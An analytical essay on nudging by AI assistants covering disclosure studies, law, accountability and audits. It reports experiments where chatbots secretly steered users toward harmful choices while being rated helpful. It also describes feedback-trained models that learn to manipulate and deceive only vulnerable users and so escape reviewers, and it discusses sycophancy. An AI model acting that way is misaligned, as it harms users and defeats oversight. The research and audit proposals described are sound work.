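*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people were more likely to do what a nudge encouraged when a message disclosed it. That advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the studies that also had a group with no nudge, but they found no sign that disclosure made nudges less effective. Defaults account for 88% of the results, and only two of the studies took place in the field, so this is weak evidence about the reminders, comparisons and wording that make up most of what an assistant does.

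### Disclosed is not the same as understood

Michaelsen raises the more basic problem that many participants don't take in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third noticed a pre-selected option unaided, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out.

Telling people about a default may change its average effect only slightly, even if noticing the default makes a large difference. Suppose a default moves people who don't notice it by 10 points and people who do by only 5. If a third notice, the average effect is (⅔ × 10) + (⅓ × 5) = 8.3 points. If a message raises that share to 60%, the average is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 5) = 7 points. Noticing halves the effect, but an experiment testing the message would show a drop of only 1.3 points, which a study with a few hundred people would almost certainly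 miss.

The experiments also tend to give participants a reason to comply. In the most common task, the default is to answer extra survey questions for no pay. This benefits the researcher, who may also decide whether the participant gets paid for the main survey. Participants can then read a message pointing out the default as an instruction. One such message told them that complying would guarantee that the researchers achieved their objectives. In another study, the message alone changed behaviour more than the default did.

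Bovens's prediction is more plausible than the averages suggest. Researchers know roughly what happens when they attach a message to a default, but much less about what happens when people understand the nudge and have something to lose.

### If a nudge survives disclosure

If the averages are right and disclosure barely weakens a nudge, a company loses its best excuse for secrecy, which is that the user would order a curry if told why the omelette was listed first. The timing of disclosure also matters. Michaelsen reports that people sometimes thought less of whoever set a default when they learned about it afterwards, but generally not when they learned about it in advance.

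*To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) goes further and concludes that people who keep following a nudge after learning about it and how it works signal that they don't object to the choice. It also concludes that if a nudge stops working once people know this, a government can't legitimately use it in secret and gains nothing from using it openly.

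The second half of this seems right for a government, and for an assistant that claims to be helping. The first half is too generous. People in the end-of-life care experiment knew that others had received the opposite default, so the ticked boxes were not advice. The boxes still influenced them, and Levy's explanation, that people follow a default because they reasonably read it as a recommendation, can't account for this. Someone who leans towards a feeding tube because a box was ticked at random has not endorsed anything.

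The finding that nudges survive disclosure means that designers can be open about them without losing much of their effect. But if people behave much the same after a warning, the warning hasn't given them much control or protection. Disclosing a harmful nudge is honest, but it would be better to remove it.

### Assistants with hidden aims

Those experiments used fixed forms and messages. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether people notice steering in a conversation. They asked 233 people to make decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

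Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was meant to help. A second had a secret target among the harmful options, and its instructions offered 100 points for getting the participant to choose that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three received the participant's personality traits from a short questionnaire.

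In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the purchase scenarios, the figure was about 60% with the manipulative versions. For the helpful version, an earlier draft gives 36% in its abstract and 28% in its results. A revision from December 2025 replaces these percentages with odds ratios and calls the findings preliminary. With either figure, the manipulative versions clearly led to more harmful choices, but the exact size of the difference is not reliable.

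Depending on the version and the type of decision, 76% to 87% of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. For the honest assistant, the shares were 87% and 98%. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could easily have missed the manipulation. Participants may have noticed the steering and still found the assistant helpful, as a customer can with a pushy salesman. Sabour and colleagues also looked for signs of suspicion in what participants wrote about the assistant.

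In the purchase scenarios, 13% of people who used the second version mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of those who used the third, which had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did with either version. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have had doubts they didn't mention. Still, the list of tactics made the assistant easier to catch without making it clearly more effective. An assistant that pursues the wrong aim in ordinary helpful language may be harder to notice.

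The participants were choosing for an imaginary customer and had nothing at stake. They might have been more careful with their own money. Because every version had information about their personality traits, the experiment can't show whether that information made the manipulation more effective.

### Signals the user didn't know they were sending

An assistant can also adapt to information that the user never typed. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. In the other two, it received neither.

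During the first half of the session, participants didn't know about this. They rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Halfway through, the experimenter told them. In the second half, ratings were lower overall, and the advantage from having the data shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33.

The ratings fell suddenly at the halfway mark instead of drifting down, which fits an effect of the disclosure better than tiredness. But the disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or boredom with the task could still have contributed. Telling only half the participants would make it easier to separate these effects.

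The results for opinions differed from those for ratings. Across the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the data and in 12 of 46 when it did not. Wei and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap shrank after disclosure, although with so few people they could have missed a change. If the pattern holds up, telling people about the sensing makes them think less of the persuader without making them much harder to persuade.

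One participant's comment illustrates the gap between type and token transparency. They knew that the chatbot was using their body's signals, but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The researchers had little evidence of this either. With the data, the chatbot asked fewer questions and had slightly shorter conversations, but we don't know whether that made it more persuasive. We also don't know how much the data themselves contributed, since the chatbot always received them together with the instructions to adapt. A chatbot given the instructions and someone else's heart rate would have been a useful comparison.

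### Why reading the transcripts is not enough

If users can't spot the steering, perhaps inspectors could find it by searching conversations for manipulative language. The largest of the three experiments suggests that this would miss a lot. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. (This is separate from the five-day trial of personalised chatbots led by a researcher of the same name.)

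Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with a model that was secretly told to push them towards one side using manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model that had the same secret goal but was not told to manipulate them and was told not to deceive them. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

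In the policy conversations, another language model searched the replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. The two models did not clearly differ in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to sign, so counting cues would have been a poor way for an inspector to compare their influence.

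Individual cues were no better as a guide. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or raised doubts about the world around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for testing so many. The model might also have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting.

Counting cues is still useful, because Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails, and a count measures attempts. Their measure of success also includes people whom the model convinced with sound arguments, so the cues may have added little because the arguments caused most of the change. But to find out whether an assistant changes what people do, an inspector has to measure their behavior. The inspector also can't rely on results from another country,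 since nearly all the comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed different rates of change.

Transcripts alone also can't show whether a personalised assistant chose a remark to suit a particular user's bias, a limit this experiment didn't test. A remark about the neighbours reads the same whether a company sends it to everyone or picks it for the one user who is easily swayed by comparisons. An inspector would need to see how the system chose the remark.

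### When nobody knows why a message works

Sometimes even that would not help, because nobody could state a reason for the choice. Suppose a system tries thousands of wordings on the takeaway user and similar people, and learns that they cook more often after a short reply that opens with a remark about the weather. The company can see that this works, but it doesn't know whether the remark puts people in a good mood, makes a trip to the door seem unpleasant, or distracts them from their hunger.

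People already use nudges without fully understanding how they work. Researchers still disagree about why defaults are effective, and Bruns and colleagues list inertia, implied advice and social norms as candidate explanations. Few people would argue that employers should abandon pension defaults until psychologists agree. But an employer at least knows what it did and can point to the pre-ticked box, whereas a learned system may influence people through small differences in length, tone and punctuation, spread over a whole conversation, that nobody can point to.

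This weakens the publicity test where it was supposed to help. The company can announce that it uses whichever wording leads more people to cook, but it can't say whether that wording informs users or confuses them, and most philosophical accounts of manipulation depend on that distinction. The remark about the weather might work by reminding people that the rider will get soaked, which gives them a reason to cook, or by making them anxious, which doesn't.

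The company could learn more by sending one group the bare fact ("Heavy rain until midnight, so deliveries are slow") and another the original wording. If the bare fact works equally well, the effect probably comes from the information. The company could also tell some users why they are getting the message and check whether it still works, though that wouldn't prove that people approve of it. A company that already runs thousands of trials could easily run these too. If it can't find an innocent explanation for a wording, it can stop using it and accept that a few more people will order curry.

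### A profile the user can correct

One remedy that would give users more than a notice is to let them read and correct the assistant's model of their biases. This works best when the model is explicit. A user who finds the line "overspends at night" can add that they work late shifts and eat their main meal at eleven. An implicit model has no such line to correct. The company could write a summary of it, but correcting the summary might not change the underlying model. Users can check by editing the summary and seeing whether the assistant's answers change.

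Users can also be wrong about themselves. A naive user may delete an accurate line from the profile and lose the six o'clock reminder that would have helped. It would be better to show users the evidence than the diagnosis, because they can check how often they cooked but not whether their beta is 0.6. If they see the evidence and still want the reminders to stop, the assistant should stop them, because users have little control over the profile if the assistant must agree to their corrections.

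### A mode without personalisation

Wei and colleagues recommend a mode in which the system doesn't use the signals. Switching to it should remove both the data and the instructions for acting on them. People should also keep access to the service, which would spare them what Mills calls the burden of avoidance.

The switch should also let users allow some uses of the same memory and refuse others. The takeaway user may want the assistant to remember a nut allergy but forget how easily comparisons sway them. If the only choice is between full memory and none, they will have to leave the bias model on to keep the allergy on record.

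A neutral mode also lets users compare answers, for example by asking what to have for dinner in both modes. One pair of answers proves little, because language models often answer the same question differently each time. But if a restaurant kept appearing in the neutral answers and not in the personalised ones, it would be worth asking why.

The mode won't remove every influence on the user's choice. The company also has to choose a default mode, and most users will probably stay in it.

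### A reason with each suggestion

An assistant comes closest to token transparency when it gives a reason for each suggestion. If it says "I put the omelette first because you said this morning that you wanted to cook," the user can see the nudge, its purpose and the evidence behind it, and can reply that they've changed their mind.

When an assistant explains why it ranked a list of options as it did, it has to give the real reason. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any ranking, including one that somebody paid for. Suppose an assistant lists an omelette first and says this is because of a remark the user made that morning. An inspector can test the explanation by deleting the remark from the assistant's memory and asking again. If the omelette still comes first, the remark wasn't the reason for its ranking.

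Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that fitting an explanation to a user's own criteria can also steer the user's decision, especially when the explanation is inaccurate but plausible. If this user cares about money, the assistant can find a financial argument for the omelette even if it ranked the omelette first for another reason.

Calboli is more hopeful about tailoring and suggests that a digital service could fit its disclosures to each person, since deliberative and intuitive people may need different ones. The idea is sensible if the company judges a disclosure by whether users understand it, but judging it by whether they then accept the suggestion would make the disclosure another nudge.

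### Comparing answers across users

The remaining remedy would let someone compare what different users are shown, much as a shared counter does. An independent inspector could set up test accounts that are identical except for one feature, such as a history of giving in to social comparisons, and ask the same question from each. If the assistant mentions what the neighbours do only to the susceptible accounts, it is targeting that weakness.

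Blatant targeting is easier to detect. Suppose the remark appears in 30% of answers to susceptible accounts and 10% of answers to the others. About 60 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. With rates of 12% and 10%, the inspector would need about 3,800 from each. A machine could still check that many, but the inspector also has to know which difference to look for, and a learned system may not use anything as obvious as the neighbours.

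Test accounts make no real choices, so they can reveal that answers differ but not whether the difference changes what people do. To find that out, the company would have to switch the bias model off for a random group of consenting users and let the inspector compare their choices with everyone else's. An audit trail would help with both questions. Wei and colleagues propose recording which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions for adapting were active. An inspector could use such a log to find out at least whether the sentence about the neighbours went to every user.

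All of these remedies depend on the company's cooperation, and a company that profits from late-night orders has little reason to offer it.

### What European law forbids

The best-known legal ban on manipulation by AI is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Among other practices, it prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

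Present bias isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so the takeaway user would normally have to rely on the first prohibition. An invented statistic about the neighbours is plainly deceptive, but neither an unwanted curry nor a home-cooked omelette is a significant harm. The significant-harm threshold therefore excludes most of the steering this user is likely to meet, whether it helps or exploits them. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, whereas they also count damage to a person's reasoning.

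The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour in effect, even if that isn't their objective, and the Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. A company therefore can't escape the ban merely because its system discovered the technique by itself. The preamble also mentions harm that accumulates over time. If an assistant's tricks led a user to order one extra $20 meal a week, it would cost them $1,040 a year, which a regulator might reasonably call significant harm for someone already in debt.

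In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions, which don't bind the courts. The guidelines accept that significant harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical, and they allow lawful persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy. This helps with clear cases of prohibited manipulation and of lawful persuasion. An unexplained list with the omelette on top falls between the two, but the harm requirement will usually settle its legal status before anyone has to decide whether it was manipulative.

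General consumer law has no such threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers in ways likely to change what they buy, so it could cover a delivery company's false claim about the neighbours. But it usually judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, or the average member of a targeted group. That standard suits an advertisement that thousands of people see better than a true sentence that a system has chosen for its effect on one person.

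The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act against dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so as of December 2026 the planned Act does not yet bind any assistant.

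## What changes when one company's assistant steers millions

If the law leaves most everyday steering alone, a lot depends on who does the steering and who can hold them to account. In the debate about nudging, the choice architect is usually a public official, whom voters and journalists can question. An assistant's developer may steer more people than most governments do, but it answers mainly to its customers and investors.

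### Control over whoever does the nudging

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that a government may nudge people if they control its power to nudge. He is answering an objection from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Republicans think people are unfree whenever somebody has power over their lives that they don't control, even if that person never uses it. Schmidt calls this "alien control". A nudge can involve alien control even when people could ignore it or when it gets them what they want.

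He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet, but can have it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with what this person eats without imposing their own will. The takeaway user's lock on the delivery app works the same way if they can cancel it from the next day. If they could never cancel it, they would lose control after consenting only once.

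People can control something without constantly attending to it. A rider can leave the reins slack while the horse goes the right way and still be in control, because they would pull if it turned. Similarly, citizens can control a pension default if they could find out about it, object and get it changed, even if few ever do. Schmidt doesn't think elections are enough for this, so he also wants courts, regulators and campaign groups that keep watch on particular policies. He argues that nudges are no harder to oversee than other policies, since most shoppers couldn't say how European subsidies and tariffs affect the vegetables they can buy.

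The takeaway user has this kind of control over a rule they set for themselves, but not over a hidden bias model, because they won't correct steering they don't notice.

Schmidt thinks companies' nudges usually amount to alien control. Health clubs, for example, lock optimistic customers into contracts they will hardly use. He wants governments to contain this power by banning some private nudges, requiring better defaults, or adding nudges of their own, such as traffic-light labels on food. A government could likewise require assistants to start with the bias model switched off. But his argument only works if citizens control their government and the government can control the company. Kenyans who use an American company's assistant can't vote in the United States, and their own government may have little leverage over the company.

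### Who answers for an automated nudge

A cafeteria director who puts the fruit first can explain why she did it. Mills and Sætra (2022) ask in *The autonomous choice architect* who is responsible when no person chose the nudge. They imagine a restaurant that starts with a printed menu, then moves to an app that shows one menu until five o'clock and another in the evening. Finally, the restaurant has a learning system use data on each customer to choose the menus that maximise long-term profit. At that point, nobody at the company can explain why a particular customer sees a particular menu.

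Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" in such cases, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they couldn't predict or control. Mills and Sætra reply that people still made the important decisions when they wrote the program, chose to use it in this restaurant, told it what to maximise, decided which parts of the menu it could change, and shaped the data it learned from.

This seems right about blame, because a company that can't predict individual menus can still predict that a system built to maximise profit will sometimes exploit a customer's weakness. But even if the company accepts blame, it can't defend each menu as the director can defend the fruit, so critics should ask it to defend the goal it gave the system. For the takeaway user, it matters a great deal whether the developer told the assistant to maximise home-cooked dinners, dinners the user was glad about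 the next day, or time spent with the assistant.

Several companies may also share these decisions. For example, one might train the model, another might build a meal-planning app on it, and a supermarket might supply the product data. Each can then blame the others. Mills and Sætra suggest that practitioners ask whether they could explain how their system will nudge a randomly chosen person, and what that person could do about it. The second question is easier to act on because a company can offer a complaints process even if it can't explain every answer.

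### A government, a shop and a developer

| | Government | Supermarket | Assistant's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual aim | Public welfare, and re-election | Profit from sales | Subscriptions, usage, and possibly advertising or commissions |
| Oversight | Voters, courts, the press | Consumer law, the press | Consumer law, some AI law, its own published rules |
| What outsiders can inspect | A form or policy that applies to many people | A shelf that every customer sees | Private answers that differ between users |
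| Ease of leaving | Easy to opt out of one nudge, hard to leave the country | Easy if there is another shop nearby | Easy to open a rival, harder to move years of memory |

A supermarket earns money from the chocolate by the till even if customers regret buying it. A developer funded by subscriptions has some reason to care whether users are glad they took its advice, because they might cancel. Users can also leave an assistant much more easily than citizens can leave a country, which is a reason to demand less democratic control over a developer than over a government.

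But people leave an assistant over bad steering only if they notice it, and they often don't. Leaving also gets harder as the assistant gets more useful. After three years, it has a record of the takeaway user's allergies, shifts and favourite recipes, which a rival would have to collect again.

### When the errors all point the same way

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and its bias model wrongly classifies 3% of them, all late-shift workers, as having present bias. The assistant then makes 3 million people worse off by steering them away from takeaways that really are their best dinner.

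Now suppose these 100 million people each ask a friend instead, and the friends are also wrong 3% of the time. Again, 3 million people get bad advice, and each loses as much as before. So scale doesn't make a mistake worse for the person who suffers it, but it does change how the mistakes combine.

Friends make different mistakes, so if half of their bad advice favours cooking and half favours takeaway, the effects on restaurants nearly cancel out. If their errors are independent, the difference would usually be under 2,000 meals. The assistant steers everyone the same way, so all 3 million orders disappear. If each is a $20 meal once a week, late-night restaurants lose $60 million a week in sales, and some may close. Then even people who have never used the assistant have fewer places to eat. A nudge that reaches enough people can therefore remove options indirectly, even though nudges are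 supposed to leave every option open.

Second opinions also help less. Someone who asks three friends and follows the majority gets bad advice only if at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

Only about 265,000 of the 100 million would get bad advice. If they instead asked three assistants that had learned the same mistake from the same data, 3 million still would. Real friends often read the same news and share the same prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent, but those errors probably vary more than the errors of closely related models.

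The assistant's mistakes also keep affecting the same people. A friend who misjudges the nurse may get it right once she has explained her shifts, but the assistant could misjudge her every night, along with millions of others who work late.

On the other hand, a company can correct a shared mistake with one update, while 3 million friends would have to be corrected one by one. But the company has to find the mistake first. If the 3% rated the assistant one star lower than everyone else did, its average rating would fall by only 0.03 stars. The company would have to compare results for different groups of users, such as shift workers, instead of relying on the average.

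### Whether everyone stops experimenting

Koralus has a deeper worry about shared steering that would apply even if the assistant made no mistakes today. He says markets and science work because many people try different things and correct one another, with no central office setting most prices or deciding which theories are true. He thinks their ability to adapt matters more than how good their current answers are, because the world keeps changing.

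Pensions illustrate this. For much of the twentieth century, many employers promised a pension based on salary, so employees could sensibly accept it without thinking about it. When employers and governments changed the system, that habit became harmful. Koralus suggests that the old arrangement may also have left people less able to cope with the change. Today's defaults often put savings into index funds, which hold shares in a broad range of listed companies. That may be sensible now, but it would be less so if a few privately owned AI companies captured much of the economy's growth. Koralus questions whether people who have never had to think about their savings could adapt to such a change, though he doesn't predict it.

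Dinner is a smaller example. Among people who get home late, some cook a big pot of stew on Sunday, some eat their main meal at lunch, and some find a cheap place with decent soup. Their friends copy what works. If an assistant steers everyone towards a quick omelette at ten, fewer people will discover alternatives like the stew.

A defender of choice engines can reply that personalisation preserves this variety. The assistant might suggest stew to one user, soup to another and an early lunch to a third. Personalisation might even increase variety, since people choosing without an assistant tend to copy their neighbours and eat at the same chains.

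Koralus answers that even personalised suggestions come from one model of how the world works. A million users might get a million different recipes, all based on the assumption that a late takeaway is a lapse. Trying those recipes would not test the assumption. He thinks people would give up even more control if the system revised its own model and values.

Koralus is right that different answers can share a mistake. But a company could also learn from variety better than neighbours do, by leaving some users unsteered and asking how their choices turned out. The company would then own most of what it learned, however, and decide which results to measure. Koralus also gives no data on whether assistants make people's choices more alike. Researchers could test this by giving some people an assistant for a year and comparing the range of things they try with that of people who went without.

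Personalised steering is also harder for the public to scrutinise. In the extreme case, Koralus says, the only thing people would have in common is a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

### What a seller gains from a customer's mistake

The discussion so far has assumed a developer with good intentions. Sellers often have other aims, and a model of users' biases would be valuable to them. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) argue that algorithms that predict what each person will pay can help well-informed customers but harm those who lack information or have biases. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) develop the argument at book length in *Algorithmic Harm*.

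In an invented example, a recipe service costs its seller $1 a month per customer. The takeaway user expects to use it a lot and thinks it is worth $14, but will get $10 of value from it. The table shows what happens to five customers if the seller charges everyone the same price, and if it charges each person the most they would pay.

| Customer | Thinks it is worth | Really worth | Gain or loss at one price of $10 | Gain or loss at a personal price |
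|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | $14 | $14 | +$4 | $0 |
| The takeaway user | $14 | $10 | $0 | −$4 |
| Cara | $6 | $6 | Doesn't buy | $0 |
| Dan | $6 | $0 | Doesn't buy | −$6 |

With a single price, the seller does best at $10, where three people buy and it makes 3 × $9 = $27. With personal prices, all five buy and it makes $45. Half of the extra $18 comes from buyers' mistakes. The seller makes $4 more from the takeaway user and $5 from Dan, who buys something useless to him that he wouldn't have bought at $10.

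The other half comes from people who made no mistake. Ben no longer gets a bargain, but he still gets what he pays for. Cara can now afford the service, or at least thinks it is worth the price, which is why Bar-Gill finds some personal pricing reasonable. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), he says the harm is much larger when someone pays more only because of "a greater cognitive bias".

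The seller can set these prices without knowing who is biased. It only has to predict that Ben and the takeaway user would both pay $14. A helpful assistant would have to tell a bias from a preference, so exploiting a bias can take less knowledge than correcting it.

A seller that does know about the bias could also advertise in the morning, when the user is most confident about cooking, and avoid reminding them how rarely they have opened the app. CEME's review, *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, notes that the book also extends its analysis to labour markets and politics.

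The user's own assistant could protect them by pointing out that they have dropped two similar services, or by finding a rival that charges $5. Personalized prices are hard to sustain when every customer can compare offers. But this protection works only if the assistant doesn't share its model of the user's biases with sellers or take a commission from them.

Bar-Gill and colleagues favour better disclosure to consumers, more transparency about algorithms, and in some cases regulation of how companies design them. A ban on all personalisation would also hurt people like Cara. *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2026) discusses both the benefits of personalisation and the drawbacks of banning it. A narrower rule could stop companies from using data about a customer's self-control to set prices, while still allowing student discounts.

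### Training an assistant to please

A developer can also exploit its users unintentionally if it trains the assistant to win their approval. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who gave the model feedback similar to a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to get good feedback through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

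That would be hard to catch. If 2% of an assistant's users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads one conversation from each of 20 random users has a 67% chance of seeing none of them (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Williams and Carroll also caution against relying on further safety training, or on a second model that filters outputs, to solve the problem.

Their experiment shows what such training can do, but it doesn't show that commercial assistants behave this way now. Later research has mostly looked at a milder problem, sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Brief conversations with such a model left people less willing to resolve a quarrel and more convinced they were right. They also trusted the model more,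 so training models on their feedback could make the problem worse.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) likewise blames training that rewards short-term approval, and cites updates that OpenAI withdrew because they were too flattering. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to earlier stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then imitate example answers. If that is right, developers can't simply say they gave users what they wanted, because the developers chose the examples. This account doesn't refute Williams and Carroll, since training on approval could still amplify a tendency that began earlier, or teach a model to target particular people.

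In the morning, a sycophantic assistant would praise the takeaway user's plan to cook, and at ten that night it would agree that they deserve a curry. The user might give both answers a thumbs-up, but the assistant wouldn't have helped them notice that the two conflict.

### Nudges aimed at the assistant

When an assistant shops for a user, sellers can try to nudge the assistant instead. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), eight models played a game that people had played in an earlier study. Players chose between baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was inside.

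People chose a particular basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default almost every time. This made sense, because the default basket held the most prizes. With the default, average scores rose from 163 to 180 points for GPT-4o and from 161 to 175 for people.

Suggestions did more damage. When the game suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start, people accepted it 37% of the time, while the models accepted it 62% to 99% of the time. People still averaged 172 points, but no model averaged more than 159. Without suggestions, GPT-4o had matched people's scores. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

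Those models are old now, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 shopping agents to a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as bread and coffee. The researchers varied which product they nudged the agents towards, so if the nudges had no effect, the agents would choose the nudged product half the time.

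| Nudge | Chosen without reasoning | Chosen with extensive reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | About 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning made the agents a little less likely to accept the default and a little more likely to follow other customers. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work on an agent instead of making it harder to nudge.

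Following the satisfaction label isn't clear evidence of a weakness, though. The user hadn't said which bread they liked, so it was reasonable to choose the one other customers preferred, if the label was true. Following the default is more worrying, because a ticked box gives hardly any information about bread, but a shopper with no reason to prefer either loaf loses little by accepting it. A tougher test would give the agent a clear instruction, such as "buy the cheapest wholemeal loaf", and nudge it towards a different one.

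Still, the effect on sales could be large. If a million people let such agents choose between two equally good brands of pasta, a shop could raise the number who get one brand from about 500,000 to at least 860,000 by preselecting it. It wouldn't need to know anything about them, because the same trick would work on all their assistants. Koralus expects sellers to look for such tricks, and notes that some agencies already offer to get companies mentioned in ChatGPT's answers.

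Frey and Ethayarajh found signs of this in more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They use the term "mecha-nudges" for changes that influence AI agents without making things worse for people. They measured how much a listing's text helped a language model predict whether an AI agent would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, that measure rose by over 40% of the maximum possible increase. In a study with people, the listings' usefulness to them changed little or not at all.

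Agents didn't necessarily become more likely to buy the products, since a text can also make a rejection easier to predict. Sellers may also have done it unintentionally, by copying successful listings. But listings with more of this information also tended to have more reviews, a rough sign of sales, and that link appeared only after ChatGPT's release.

So an assistant could correct the takeaway user's present bias and still choose a restaurant because of its "top rated" badge. A developer could reduce the risk by removing badges and pre-ticked boxes before the model sees the page, then putting them back to check whether its choice changes.

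### What developers promise

Three large developers have published rules relevant to steering users. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI lists human agency and honesty among five values for its models. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it. This is closest to the view that nobody can reliably tell a bias from a preference, since it starts from what users say rather than from a diagnosis of their biases. The assistant should normally help the takeaway user who asks for a curry at ten. But "what people value" leaves some room for Sunstein's approach, especially if the user set a rule that morning.

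Anthropic is stricter about methods. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, a position close to the objection that steering through biases bypasses judgment. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which resembles Thaler and Sunstein's publicity test. The constitution draws on the case for strengthening judgment too, by encouraging independent thinking and accepting reliance on Claude only where people would endorse it on reflection. It would forbid mentioning the neighbours to exploit this user's weakness for comparisons, but would probably allow putting the omelette first if Claude were willing to say why.

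Microsoft's draft code is mostly about keeping models under human control, rather than about how they steer users. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), it puts that control above finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than get round the rules. This fits Schmidt's idea that people should control whoever has power over them. But being able to stop a model doesn't help users who haven't noticed that it is steering them. Of the four positions, the draft is closest, though only loosely, to the objection about bypassed judgment. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

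These rules are useful because outsiders can cite them against the companies. But each company writes its own rules, interprets them and can change them. Users have no vote on them and usually can't check whether an answer followed them. A regulator might treat a broken promise as misleading advertising, but it would be hard to prove that a company broke a promise to respect "human agency". Training a model on a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

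### A duty of loyalty

A stronger option would be to give developers a legal duty of loyalty, like the one American investment advisers owe their clients. An adviser must not put their own interests ahead of the client's, and must avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The comparison fits an assistant fairly well. Advisers and assistants both have a lot of information about a person's weaknesses and give advice that is hard to check, and people rely on both because they can't do everything themselves.

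A loyal assistant couldn't list a restaurant first because the restaurant had paid, or tell a recipe service that the user overestimates how much they will cook. Its developer couldn't train it to keep people talking so long that they lose sleep. These are the clearest abuses, and a court could forbid them without deciding which meal is better.

For assistants, the duty should ban the most serious conflicts of interest instead of relying on disclosure. People often don't take in a notice about steering, and those who do may behave much the same. A notice such as "We may receive commission from restaurants" would do little to protect the takeaway user.

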